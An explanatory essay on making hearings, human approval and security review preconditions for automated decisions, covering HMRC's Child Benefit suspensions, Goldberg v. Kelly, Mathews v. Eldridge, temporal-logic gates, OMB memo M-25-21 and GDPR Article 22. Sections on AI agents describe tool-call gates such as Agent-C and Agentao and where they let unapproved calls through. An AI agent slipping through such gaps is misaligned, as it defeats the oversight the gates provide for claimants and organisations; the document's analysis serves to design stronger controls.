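# Due-process and security review as preconditions for high-impact automated decisions

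## Due process, security review and what it means to make them preconditions

Some laws and control systems set preconditions, which forbid an action until something else has happened. A welfare office may have to hear a claimant before it stops her payments, and a government department may need an official's signed approval before it switches on a new computer system. Such preconditions come partly from two older practices, due process and security review. Due process is the duty to give a person notice, reasons and a fair chance to be heard when an authority decides against them. Security review checks whether outsiders could break into a system, misuse it or get data out of it. An organisation can do either before or after it acts, but if one is a precondition, the action may not take effect until the hearing or review has taken place.

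The UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and has recently checked claims both with and without stopping payments first. In 2025 the Home Office matched benefit records against airline data and gave HMRC the names of claimants who seemed to have left the country. Between August and October HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, and in each one it stopped payments immediately, then wrote to the claimant asking for proof of UK residence. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, HMRC later confirmed that 59% of these claimants were eligible and restored their payments with arrears. Some had booked a flight and never taken it, while others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border. HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026,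 but claimants now have a month to prove that they are eligible, and their payments continue in the meantime.

HMRC told the auditors that staff, not an automated process, made the decision to suspend. The case is still a fair model for automated decisions, because HMRC used a data match to select the claimants and had dropped its main check on that match.

### What counts as a precondition

A precondition is a requirement that someone must meet before an action may take effect. Otherwise, the action is blocked or has no legal force. The gate is the software or procedure that checks the requirement and allows or blocks the action. An adverse action is a decision that takes something from a person or denies them something, such as ending a benefit or imposing a penalty. A high-impact decision is any decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person's rights, safety, money or access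 to services. This term is broader than "adverse action", and its exact scope varies by law.

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by itself using software tools. Ordinary benefits software follows steps fixed by its programmers, so they know which step stops a payment and can put a check there. An agent may reach the same result through steps that nobody planned.

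Several other kinds of rule can be mistaken for preconditions, and the Child Benefit exercise included most of them. Back payment and compensation are remedies, which come after the action and repair some of the harm. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

HMRC also monitored the exercise, but a duty to monitor doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the results. HMRC counted calls from claimants, and in about mid-October it saw from the rising numbers that something had gone wrong. In the week of 20 October it still opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week.

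HMRC's Customer Charter is a statement of principle that commits it to simplicity, but HMRC still sent people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The National Audit Office judged the form inconsistent with the charter, which came with no required check that could have stopped HMRC from sending the letter.

The check that HMRC dropped is a harder case. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs that flagged claimants were still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. At a workshop in May 2025, the team moved this check to the end of the process because the temporary staff who would be doing the work could not manage it. The check had worked as a precondition while it lasted, but the people running the process could remove it on their own authority, and HMRC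 considered suspensions made without it no less valid. A precondition is much harder to remove when it binds the agency from outside. HMRC may also be free to withdraw the month's notice that claimants now receive, since its position is that Child Benefit legislation leaves it discretion to act where eligibility is in question.

### Goldberg v. Kelly: the hearing comes first

The classic example of an outside rule is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not cut off welfare until the recipient has had a hearing. When the New York City welfare recipients in the case sued, New York had no rule requiring notice or a hearing before termination. The city then adopted a procedure that required caseworkers to discuss any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that the person was ineligible, the recipient got a letter with reasons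 and had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official upheld the decision, aid stopped immediately.

New York's rules also offered a good remedy after the cut-off. A recipient could ask for a "fair hearing" before an independent state officer, give evidence in person, question witnesses and, if successful, collect everything the city had wrongly withheld. The rules required a hearing within ten working days of the request and a decision within twelve more, but it emerged in oral argument that officials did not keep to those limits. The city argued that an informal review before the cut-off and a full hearing after it were together enough.

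The Court disagreed, and its reasoning explains why someone would insist on a precondition even when a later remedy exists. Ending welfare during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Back pay restores the money, but only after the rent is due. The Court added that a person who must spend each day finding food is badly placed to fight a bureaucracy, so losing benefits during the dispute also makes the later remedy harder to obtain.

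The Court required a hearing before which the recipient gets timely notice with detailed reasons. At the hearing, the recipient must be able to speak to the decision-maker in person and question adverse witnesses, and may bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the decision under review, must decide only on the evidence and the legal rules, and must state his reasons. The Court did not require a full trial. It also noted that a state could skip this preliminary hearing if it kept paying until the full hearing.

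### Mathews v. Eldridge: when less will do

Six years later the Court declined to extend the rule to disability insurance. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that it had tentatively found him no longer disabled. It gave reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that the agency already had enough to establish his disability. The agency disagreed and his benefits ended. He sued, relying on *Goldberg*, and the Court ruled against him six to two. Justice Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, dissented.

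The majority opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which appears in full in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), set out three factors for deciding what process is due:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the additional safeguard would cost.

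On the private interest, the Court observed that disability insurance does not depend on financial need. A worker who loses it may have savings or a spouse's earnings, and can turn to welfare if he has neither. This is the weakest part of the reasoning, because the Court conceded that a worker wrongly cut off would wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing, and that these workers' families usually had modest resources.

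The Court based its assessment of the risk of error on the kind of evidence involved. Welfare disputes often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth, which is hard to judge on paper. Disability cases depend mostly on medical reports, which are already in writing. Eldridge could learn the agency's reasons, have a representative inspect his file, and respond in writing before his benefits were cut off, so an in-person hearing would add little.

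The parties disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Groups supporting Eldridge cited a reversal rate of 58.6%, the share of appealed reconsideration decisions that claimants won. The Court preferred to measure reversals as a share of all denials, which gave 12.2%. It then excluded errors that the agency corrected at reconsideration, where the median wait was two months, and this lowered the rate to 3.3%. None of these figures includes people who wrongly lost their benefits and never appealed. Anyone who defends an automated system by citing its low rate of successful appeals also has to account for people who were wrongly denied and didn't appeal.

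Considering the government's side, the Court expected that nearly everyone facing a cut-off would ask for a hearing if benefits continued until the hearing was over, and that the agency would recover little of what it had paid to ineligible people.

It is easy to read *Mathews* as the case where no precondition applied. But Eldridge did receive notice, reasons and a chance to reply before he lost anything. What the Court refused him was the fuller oral hearing at that stage. The three factors decide how much process must come first, and the answer can lie anywhere between a letter and something close to a trial. (Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that this balancing copes badly with automated systems, where one faulty rule produces many small errors.)

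The Child Benefit suspensions of 2025 illustrate how the American test works, although it does not bind HMRC. The private interest is moderate, because the benefit pays £27.05 a week for a first child at 2026-27 rates and families well above subsistence can also claim it. The risk of error is very high. The worst figure put to the Court in *Mathews* was a share of appealed cases, while HMRC's 59% is a share of everyone it suspended. Some of those people may have benefited from a lenient check, since HMRC eventually let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. An extra safeguard would also have helped a lot, because a simplified payroll check that HMRC ran belatedly cleared 22% of the matches by itself.

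A month's notice would have cost around £1.6 million in payments to the roughly 9,300 claimants HMRC eventually found ineligible. This assumes that their families were of average size, since families on Child Benefit have 1.7 children on average and so receive roughly £170 a month. HMRC put the gross savings from the exercise at £60 million. The factors clearly favour written notice and time to reply before any suspension. They probably do not require a hearing in person, because payslips and school letters can settle most questions about where a family lives. Paying everyone until HMRC had decided the case, as *Goldberg* would require, would have cost perhaps four times as much as a month's notice, since most of the ineligible claims took until January or February to confirm.

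### Three families of condition

Three kinds of precondition matter for automated decisions. Fair procedure covers notice, reasons, verification of the facts and a chance to object. It protects people against decisions based on wrong information or only one side of the story. Human review requires a named person to approve the action, so that a machine's output doesn't take effect before someone accountable for it has looked at it. Security review examines the system and, in its strictest form, ends with an official formally authorizing it to operate. It guards against flaws that let an intruder read records, change them or issue instructions. Such a flaw can compromise every decision the system makes, however fair the procedure is in each case.

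Security review and due process cannot replace each other. Before HMRC could use the travel data at scale, a cross-government board examined data protection, security and the legal basis for sharing the data, and recommended approval. HMRC staff then made each suspension by hand. Although the exercise had passed something close to a security review and involved people throughout, it stopped the payments of some 14,000 eligible families because HMRC did not have to hear from them first. The board's remit did not include detailed oversight of what HMRC did with the matches.

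### The price of waiting

A precondition delays correct decisions as well as wrong ones, because nobody knows in advance which are which. The majority in *Goldberg* admitted that the state would go on paying some ineligible people until their hearings and would probably never get the money back, but said that prompt hearings and better use of staff could keep the cost down. Justice Black, dissenting, thought this intolerable. He knew of no other situation in American law in which a party who denies owing money must keep paying someone too poor to return it. He also predicted that the same logic would soon require full judicial review before any cut-off, since at every stage the claimant's survival would outweigh the government's budget. In *Mathews*, the Court stopped well short of that and took up a version of Black's worry, warning that money spent on protecting people who turn out to be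 ineligible may come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

HMRC's experience so far is mixed. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in September that he expected the exercise to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024. He did not blame the month's notice, and HMRC had changed much else at the same time, including which claimants it investigates. Of about 650 new cases closed by late July, almost half were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first round. That comparison is shaky because HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by then and most were still open. In the first round, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% by February because ineligible claims took longer to confirm.

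Delay also harms claimants. Deborah Southerland, who conducts food-assistance hearings for Colorado, describes people who reach an online hearing without having received the documents (*Colorado Administrative Proceedings and Due Process*, Colorado Lawyer, 2026). Those with a reliable internet connection can get them by email within minutes, but others may have to postpone, and some feel compelled to go ahead without the documents to avoid losing more time. The number of cases adds to the pressure. One of Colorado's many hearing offices opened 9,274 cases in 2023.

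Sometimes waiting for a hearing can cause harm. *Goldberg* left in place older decisions that let officials act first and hold the hearing later when the public faces harm and the private loss matters less. One of them allowed a city to seize food unfit to eat. A warehouse owner can recover the value of poultry wrongly destroyed, but holding the hearing first would leave time for someone to sell unfit poultry.

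## How a precondition is written and enforced in software

Under *Goldberg*, a city may not end a person's welfare benefits until that person has had a hearing. Other preconditions also prohibit an action in each case until the events required for that case have occurred. A case can be a claimant, a payment or a whole computer system, and the required events can be a hearing, a signature or a completed security review. Whoever implements the precondition in software must decide which entries in the system's records count as the action and which count as the required events.

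### The rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order of events. In this notation the *Goldberg* rule takes one line:

∀c: ¬end(c) W hearing(c)

- ∀c means "for every case c".
- end(c) is the event of ending aid in case c, and hearing(c) is the event of holding a hearing in that case.
- ¬ means "not".
- W is "weak until". The formula p W q is true if p holds at every step before q first occurs. If q never occurs, p has to hold forever.

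Under weak until (W), aid continues at least until the hearing, and if there is never a hearing, aid never ends. The better-known operator U, "strong until", also requires the hearing to occur eventually. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference page for people who write such rules, defines weak until as p W q = □p ∨ (p U q), where □ means "at every step from now on" and ∨ means "or". Here p is "aid continues" and q is "a hearing occurs". A programmer who wrote U by mistake would require a hearing for every recipient, including those whose aid nobody wants to end.

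The form is standard. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 rules written for checking software in avionics, databases and other fields, and matched 92% of them to a short catalogue of patterns. The catalogue includes this form under the name "precedence".

It is easy to write a precondition that requires an earlier step but omits the conditions its result must meet. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a gate that checks an AI agent's tool calls before they run. A tool call is a structured request to run an operation, such as sending a payment or changing a record. In one example, a shop's customer-service agent may not open an order until it has looked up the customer by email address. With that rule alone, anyone could give their own email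 address and then read a stranger's order. The paper's rule therefore also requires that the lookup succeeded and that the order belongs to the customer it found.

When the law requires several events, the programmer can write a formula for each and require all of them to hold. To allow for a waiver, which is an official's recorded decision to excuse a case from a precondition, the programmer adds it to the formula as an alternative: ¬end(c) W (hearing(c) ∨ waiver(c)). Waivers then have to appear in the same log as hearings, where an auditor can count them.

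### Safety: what a gate can enforce

Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a system's steps one at a time and halts the system when the next step would break the rule. The monitor has a record of past steps and the step now requested, but no information about the future or about what the system might have done instead. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. For a rule to be a safety property:

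- each run of the system must obey or break it independently of any other possible run;
- a run that has broken it must stay broken, whatever happens next;
- every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

The *Goldberg* formula meets all of these conditions. The bad thing is an end(c) with no hearing(c) before it. Anyone reading the log can point to the entry where it happened, and a later hearing doesn't undo it.

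The gate can be simple because it needs only one yes-or-no fact per case. Each case starts as "not heard", and a hearing(c) event switches it to "heard". When a request for end(c) arrives, the gate lets it through only if case c is marked "heard". Nobody has to list the cases in advance. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) presents a method for monitoring rules that apply to every case, even when the set of cases is unlimited. It also proves that, for a restricted class of rules, the memory the method needs grows at most polynomially with the data it has processed.

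Some rules that matter to claimants cannot be enforced by monitoring a single run. Schneider's example is information flow, where whether an output leaks a secret depends on how the output would have differed if the secret had been different, which a single run cannot show. A ban on deciding benefits by nationality raises the same difficulty. A gate can check that someone carried out a discrimination review before the system went live, but it cannot detect discrimination by examining one decision at a time.

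### Liveness: no gate can make the hearing happen

A claimant also wants the hearing to take place, and that is a different rule:

∀c: □(request(c) → ◇hearing(c))

Here → means "if … then" and ◇ means "now or at some later step", so every request for a hearing must eventually lead to one. This is a liveness property, a rule that some good thing eventually happens. Dwyer and colleagues list it as "response" and note that it often accompanies a precedence rule. But a gate cannot enforce it, because however long the log grows without a hearing, one could still come later, so no step ever shows that the rule has been broken. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but the seller can still stop working and never deliver.

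If the law requires a hearing within ten days, the deadline makes the rule a safety property, because the log will show any violation at the end of the tenth day. The gate still can't enforce the rule, because it can't stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's result to cover this by separating events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the passing of time. New York's time limit for fair hearings was a deadline of this sort. Software can detect the lapse, alert a manager and book a room, but it can't make an official attend and listen.

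Schneider also points out that blocking more actions never breaks a safety property. A gate that blocks everything therefore satisfies every precondition, so a record of zero violations is weak evidence that a gate is working well. An agency would also need to count the hearings held and measure how long people waited for them.

### What happens while the gate stays shut

Because the required event may never happen, it matters what happens to people in the meantime. When a gate blocks the end of a benefit, the claimant keeps receiving it. A gate on new claims might bar an agency from paying an applicant until someone has verified her income: ∀c: ¬pay(c) W verify(c). This is the *Goldberg* formula with different events, but if nobody verifies her income, the applicant receives nothing and the rule is still satisfied.

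The agency's incentives also reverse for new claims. Under *Goldberg*, the city pays for every week of delay, so it has a reason to hold hearings promptly. Delaying a new claim saves the agency money, at least for a while, and leaves the applicant waiting without benefits.

A legislature that wants to protect applicants has to change the default, for instance by having provisional payments start if the agency hasn't decided within 30 days. Software can carry this out because it can start a payment by itself, though it can't hold a hearing. The drawback, as in *Goldberg*, is that some ineligible people get paid.

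A change in defaults can also bypass the gate without anyone modifying it. Suppose a benefit that used to continue indefinitely becomes an annual award that lapses unless the agency renews it. A claimant can then lose her income without an end(c) event, so the gate on terminations never runs.

### Where the gate has to stand

The classic account of what a gate needs comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The U.S. Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might be hostile. Anderson's panel proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet these requirements:

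- nobody can tamper with it;
- it runs on every attempt;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel then applied this standard to a Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware check confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the check switched off, so the check did not cover every attempt at access. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too big to test completely. It was also vulnerable to tampering, as testers had already broken into it in several exercises.

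For a benefits system, covering every attempt means finding every action that could leave a claimant without money. Staff might terminate the award, suspend it, set the amount to zero or change the bank account. A gate on terminations alone would have let through all of HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions. Schneider similarly warns that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its designers have found every way the system can send one. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) extends the search beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. For example, an engineer who restores last week's database after a crash may also restore last week's approvals.

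The acting system must also be unable to alter the gate. An AI agent's preconditions therefore cannot exist only in its written instructions, because the language model they are meant to control would also be responsible for enforcing them. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that stands between an agent and its tools. It treats the model as an unreliable component that outsiders may manipulate, and does not accept natural-language instructions as a security boundary.

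A small gate is easier to inspect line by line, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommend because an error that opens an unwanted route doesn't show up in normal use. Mathematical proof can go further. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Joshua Schneider, Basin and colleagues, proves a monitor for timed rules correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. The proof covers whether the monitor applies a formula correctly, but not whether the log is complete or whether the formula matches the statute, regardless of who or what translated the legal text.

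### Choices the formula leaves open

Sooner or later the hearings database will be offline or someone will leave a field blank, and the gate will lack a fact it needs. A fail-closed gate then blocks the action, while a fail-open gate allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for refusing by default and listing the conditions under which the system grants permission, because people notice wrongful refusals much sooner than wrongful permissions. If the designer forgets a legitimate case, the gate refuses it and somebody complains. When the default is to permit, a dangerous case the designer forgot gets through, and perhaps nobody ever finds out.

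It is easy to build a gate that fails closed in most places but not all. Agentao's designers intend it to fail closed when authority is unclear, and they have it reject malformed calls and unknown tools. For a tool it recognises, Agentao goes through several lists of rules. If no rule matches, it asks for confirmation only when the tool's own settings require it, and otherwise allows the call. That is sensible for a tool that searches files. But suppose someone adds a tool that changes payment records and forgets the confirmation setting. Unless the agent is in read-only mode or some rule happens to cover the tool, its calls will go through. (Jin and colleagues say plainly that Agentao offers no formal guarantee of safety.)

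Whether failing closed helps claimants depends on the action being blocked. A fail-closed check on terminations keeps people's money coming during an outage, but one on the monthly payment run would leave every claimant unpaid until an engineer fixed the database. An agency could reasonably let the payment check fail open, pay on the basis of last month's facts and check later.

If the gate opens when the log contains hearing(c), anyone who can write that entry can open the gate. The software that would end the benefit must not be able to write it, and the caseworker who proposed ending the benefit should not be able to either. Saltzer and Schroeder also look for indirect access when they determine whether a user can read a file. They ask whether he has permission, whether he can change the permission, whether he can change who may change it, and so on.

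One glossary uses "prescript" for something close to a precondition, a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. That opportunity is lost if the person asking for access can also fill in the answer.

An old approval may rest on facts that are no longer true. *Policy Monitoring in First-order Temporal Logic*, a set of lecture slides by Basin, uses the example of a research institute whose reports may contain confidential data. The author's manager must approve each report no more than ten days before publication. A gate can enforce this limit, unlike a deadline for a hearing, because it only has to refuse publication once the approval has expired.

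**Single use.** As Dwyer and colleagues note, precedence does not pair the events one to one, so a single approval can unlock any number of later actions. If c stands for a person, a hearing in 2019 satisfies the *Goldberg* formula for good, and the city could cut the same person off in 2026 without holding another. One solution is to let c stand for each proposed cut-off. Another is to add a formula that uses up the approval:

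∀c: □(pay(c) → ○(¬pay(c) W approve(c)))

The symbol ○ means "at the next step". After each payment on c, there can be no further payment on c until someone approves again.

### A payment that needs two people

Suppose a company requires a second person to approve any payment above £10,000. For each such payment p, the gate enforces ¬release(p) W approve(p), counting only approvals from someone other than the person who entered the payment. A trace lists events in the order they happened. The three traces below each contain six events and begin with Asha entering a payment of £12,000.

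| Step | Payment 41 | Payment 42 | Payment 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asha enters £12,000 | Asha enters £12,000 | Asha enters £12,000 |
| 2 | Asha attaches the invoice | Asha attaches the invoice | Asha attaches the invoice |
| 3 | Asha asks Ben to approve | Asha asks Ben to approve | Asha asks Ben to approve |
| 4 | Ben approves | Asha approves it herself | Ben approves |
| 5 | Asha requests release: **allowed** | Asha requests release: **blocked** | Asha changes the amount to £92,000 |
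| 6 | The bank confirms payment | Payment stays pending | Asha requests release: **allowed** |

The gate allows payment 41 because Ben's approval comes before the release. It blocks payment 42 because Asha's approval of her own payment doesn't count. If Ben is on holiday, a genuine supplier will have to wait for the money.

The company loses £80,000 more on payment 43 than Ben agreed to, even though the gate worked as written, because payment 43 was approved before it was released. The fault is in the formula, which identifies the payment only by its number, while Ben was approving both a number and an amount.

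One repair is to cancel the approval whenever someone amends the payment. This works only if every change produces an amendment event, and a change made directly in the database might not. It is safer to include the amount in the approval and release events. The rule then becomes ¬release(p, a) W approve(p, a) for every payment p and every amount a above the limit. The log for payment 43 contains an approval at £12,000 and none at £92,000, so the gate blocks the release. Some payment rules require each approval to be tied to a particular amount and payee. The payee matters as much as the amount, because Asha could leave the £12,000 alone and replace the supplier's account number with her own.

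Some facts the gate needs never appear in the log, so it has to look them up when the request arrives. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, a shop may send a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. Their gate, Agent-C, compares the requested method with the order record before the refund runs. It let no violations through in their tests, but its gift card check is looser than the policy because it accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, without checking whether the customer already has that card.

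A record can change even after a fresh lookup. If the gate reads £12,000 and the payment software reads the record again a second later, Asha can change the amount in between. Saltzer and Schroeder advise suspicion of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The company can lock the record from the check until the money has been sent, or have the gate give the payment software the amount and account number it checked.

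None of this would catch Asha if she entered the £92,000 as ten payments of £9,200. Each would be a separate case below the limit, so the gate would never require Ben's approval. To stop her, the company would have to apply the limit to each supplier's total payments over a period such as a month.

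## Deciding which decisions are high-impact

The £10,000 limit at Asha's company is a trigger, the test that decides whether a precondition applies at all. Laws on automated decisions have triggers too. Suppose a law says that a high-impact system u may not go live until an official has signed for it:

∀u: high(u) → (¬deploy(u) W sign(u))

If high(u) is false, the formula is true whatever happens next, so whoever classifies the system decides whether the precondition applies. A gate can read the size of a payment from a record, but somebody has to judge whether a system is high-impact, and the organisation that wants to use the system often makes that judgement.

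Lawmakers have tried three kinds of test for deciding which automated decisions are high-impact. The first is how seriously the decision affects a person. This is close to the reason for requiring review, but it leaves room to argue about what counts as serious. The second is how much of the decision the machine makes. This addresses the worry that nobody is paying attention, but an organisation may avoid the requirement by adding a person who does very little. The third is whether the system's use is on a fixed list, such as hiring or lending. This is easy to check but misses uses the drafters didn't foresee. Most laws combine these tests and exempt any system that fails even one.

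### The "principal basis" test

The main American example for federal agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. It defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, or health and safety.

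Human oversight doesn't by itself take a system out of the definition. The definition also refers to "a" principal basis, which suggests that a decision can have several. But the memorandum does not specify how much weight makes a basis "principal". If a benefits officer reads a risk score alongside medical reports and a claimant's letter, the agency can plausibly call the score one input among many.

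M-25-21 also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit. The presumption covers only uses in which the AI serves as a principal basis for the decision, so the agency must still determine whether it does. In practice, the list mostly adds procedural steps when an official decides that a listed use is not high-impact. The official must document the decision and notify the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule it, and the agency must publish a summary.

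The memorandum does not cover systems that follow only human-written rules, because it does not count them as AI. It covers a very simple statistical model, but not a program that stops a benefit whenever the claimant's name appears on a list of departing travellers. That is an odd place to draw the line, since written rules can be faulty too and the claimant loses the same money either way.

### What must come before deployment

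M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, and two of them are clearly preconditions. The agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. If a vendor won't share its code or data, the agency can test the system from outside by querying it and studying the answers.

The impact assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its costs, and its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must then sign to accept the risk. (This is separate from the security authorization that a federal system also needs.)

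The signature is the nearest thing here to a gate. The signing official must receive the reviewer's comments but can go ahead despite them. The memorandum encourages agencies to choose signatories who are accountable for the results the AI is meant to deliver. These people probably understand the system well, but they may also have the most to gain from launching it.

The other practices are monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, and collecting feedback from users and the public. None of them gives a person a hearing before the agency acts against her. Agencies must offer "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate", but this is a remedy after the fact. *Goldberg* still applies where it did before, because a memorandum can't displace a constitutional ruling, but M-25-21 adds nothing to it. By its own terms, the memorandum also creates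 no rights for the public, so a claimant who discovers that nobody signed the assessment can't use it to get the decision reversed.

### Waivers, pilots and reclassification

An agency can ask its Chief AI Officer to waive a practice. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system, that the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify each year that it is still valid. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) repeats the duty to provide information about waivers. The National Archives also limits its waivers to "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

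Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. The agency must still let people opt in or out where possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable. M-25-21 sets no maximum scale or duration, so a pilot could affect many people before anyone had to finish an impact assessment.

An agency can most easily avoid the seven practices by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Like a waiver, this decision requires a written explanation and a public summary, but it requires no system-specific risk assessment or yearly renewal, and it removes all seven practices at once. An agency choosing the easiest lawful route would reclassify systems often and rarely seek waivers.

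M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put the practices in place. An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that still doesn't comply.

### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its report, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes very uneven results.

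The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most, filling in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. This is the best available sign that the duty to stop noncompliant uses had some effect, although the department reported its own compliance and may redeploy the uses it moved to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor also said that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply.

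NASA's case shows why an agency's statement needs checking against its records. A spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring protocols as in progress.

The Environmental Protection Agency changed an AI records-management system from high-impact to not high-impact. Its one deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. These changes may well have been correct, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision. But an outsider can't tell whether an agency reclassified a system to correct a mistake or to avoid the requirements, and the agency saves the same work either way.

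The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions. That doesn't prove they had skipped the practices, and Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. But it uses some of the most sensitive systems in government, including Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph a person and confirm their identity by biometric matching. M-25-21 includes no penalty for missing the deadline.

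OMB's combined inventory, published later that month, gives a better idea of how agencies used the exemptions. It contains about 3,600 uses, of which 12% are high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies classed another 110 as "presumed high-impact but determined not to be", roughly one for every four uses they accepted as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, said many agencies had justified these exemptions on the grounds that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow".

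Waivers rarely appear. FedScoop described one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department did not classify the tool as high-impact, so the review requirement did not apply to it.

The high-impact share was also lower than in 2024, when about 16% of uses fell into the older "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories. The drop is weaker evidence of evasion than it seems, since the definitions changed and NASA added about 400 entries, mostly because it began reporting research uses. Without those entries, the share would be about 13.5%.

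Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested asking whether the AI plays any part in the decision-making process. This test would be much easier to apply and harder to evade. It would also cover many minor uses, so an agency would need either lighter requirements for some of them or many more staff.

### Europe: decisions made "solely" by machine

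Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes software that follows written rules, which M-25-21 does not cover. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

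Because the rule covers decisions that are "solely" automated, having a person approve every result might seem to take a decision outside it. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this. Under their guidelines, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. Reviewers with that authority may still miss errors.

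The question is harder when one company produces a score and another acts on it. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but would not give the details. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

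The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and the lender could say a person had been involved. The lender would also often be unable to explain the score. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they do not invoke it.

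The ruling closes a large gap, but it makes whether a credit score counts as a regulated decision depend on how the lender uses it. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score almost always led to the refusal of a consumer loan. Another lender might give the same score little weight. A credit agency therefore can't tell whether it is making regulated decisions without knowing how its customers use its scores.

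In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would set out when fully automated decisions are allowed instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also say that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would settle a dispute in favour of businesses, since on a strict reading automation isn't "necessary" when a person could do the job. The article would still cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The proposal can't become law until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, agree on a text.

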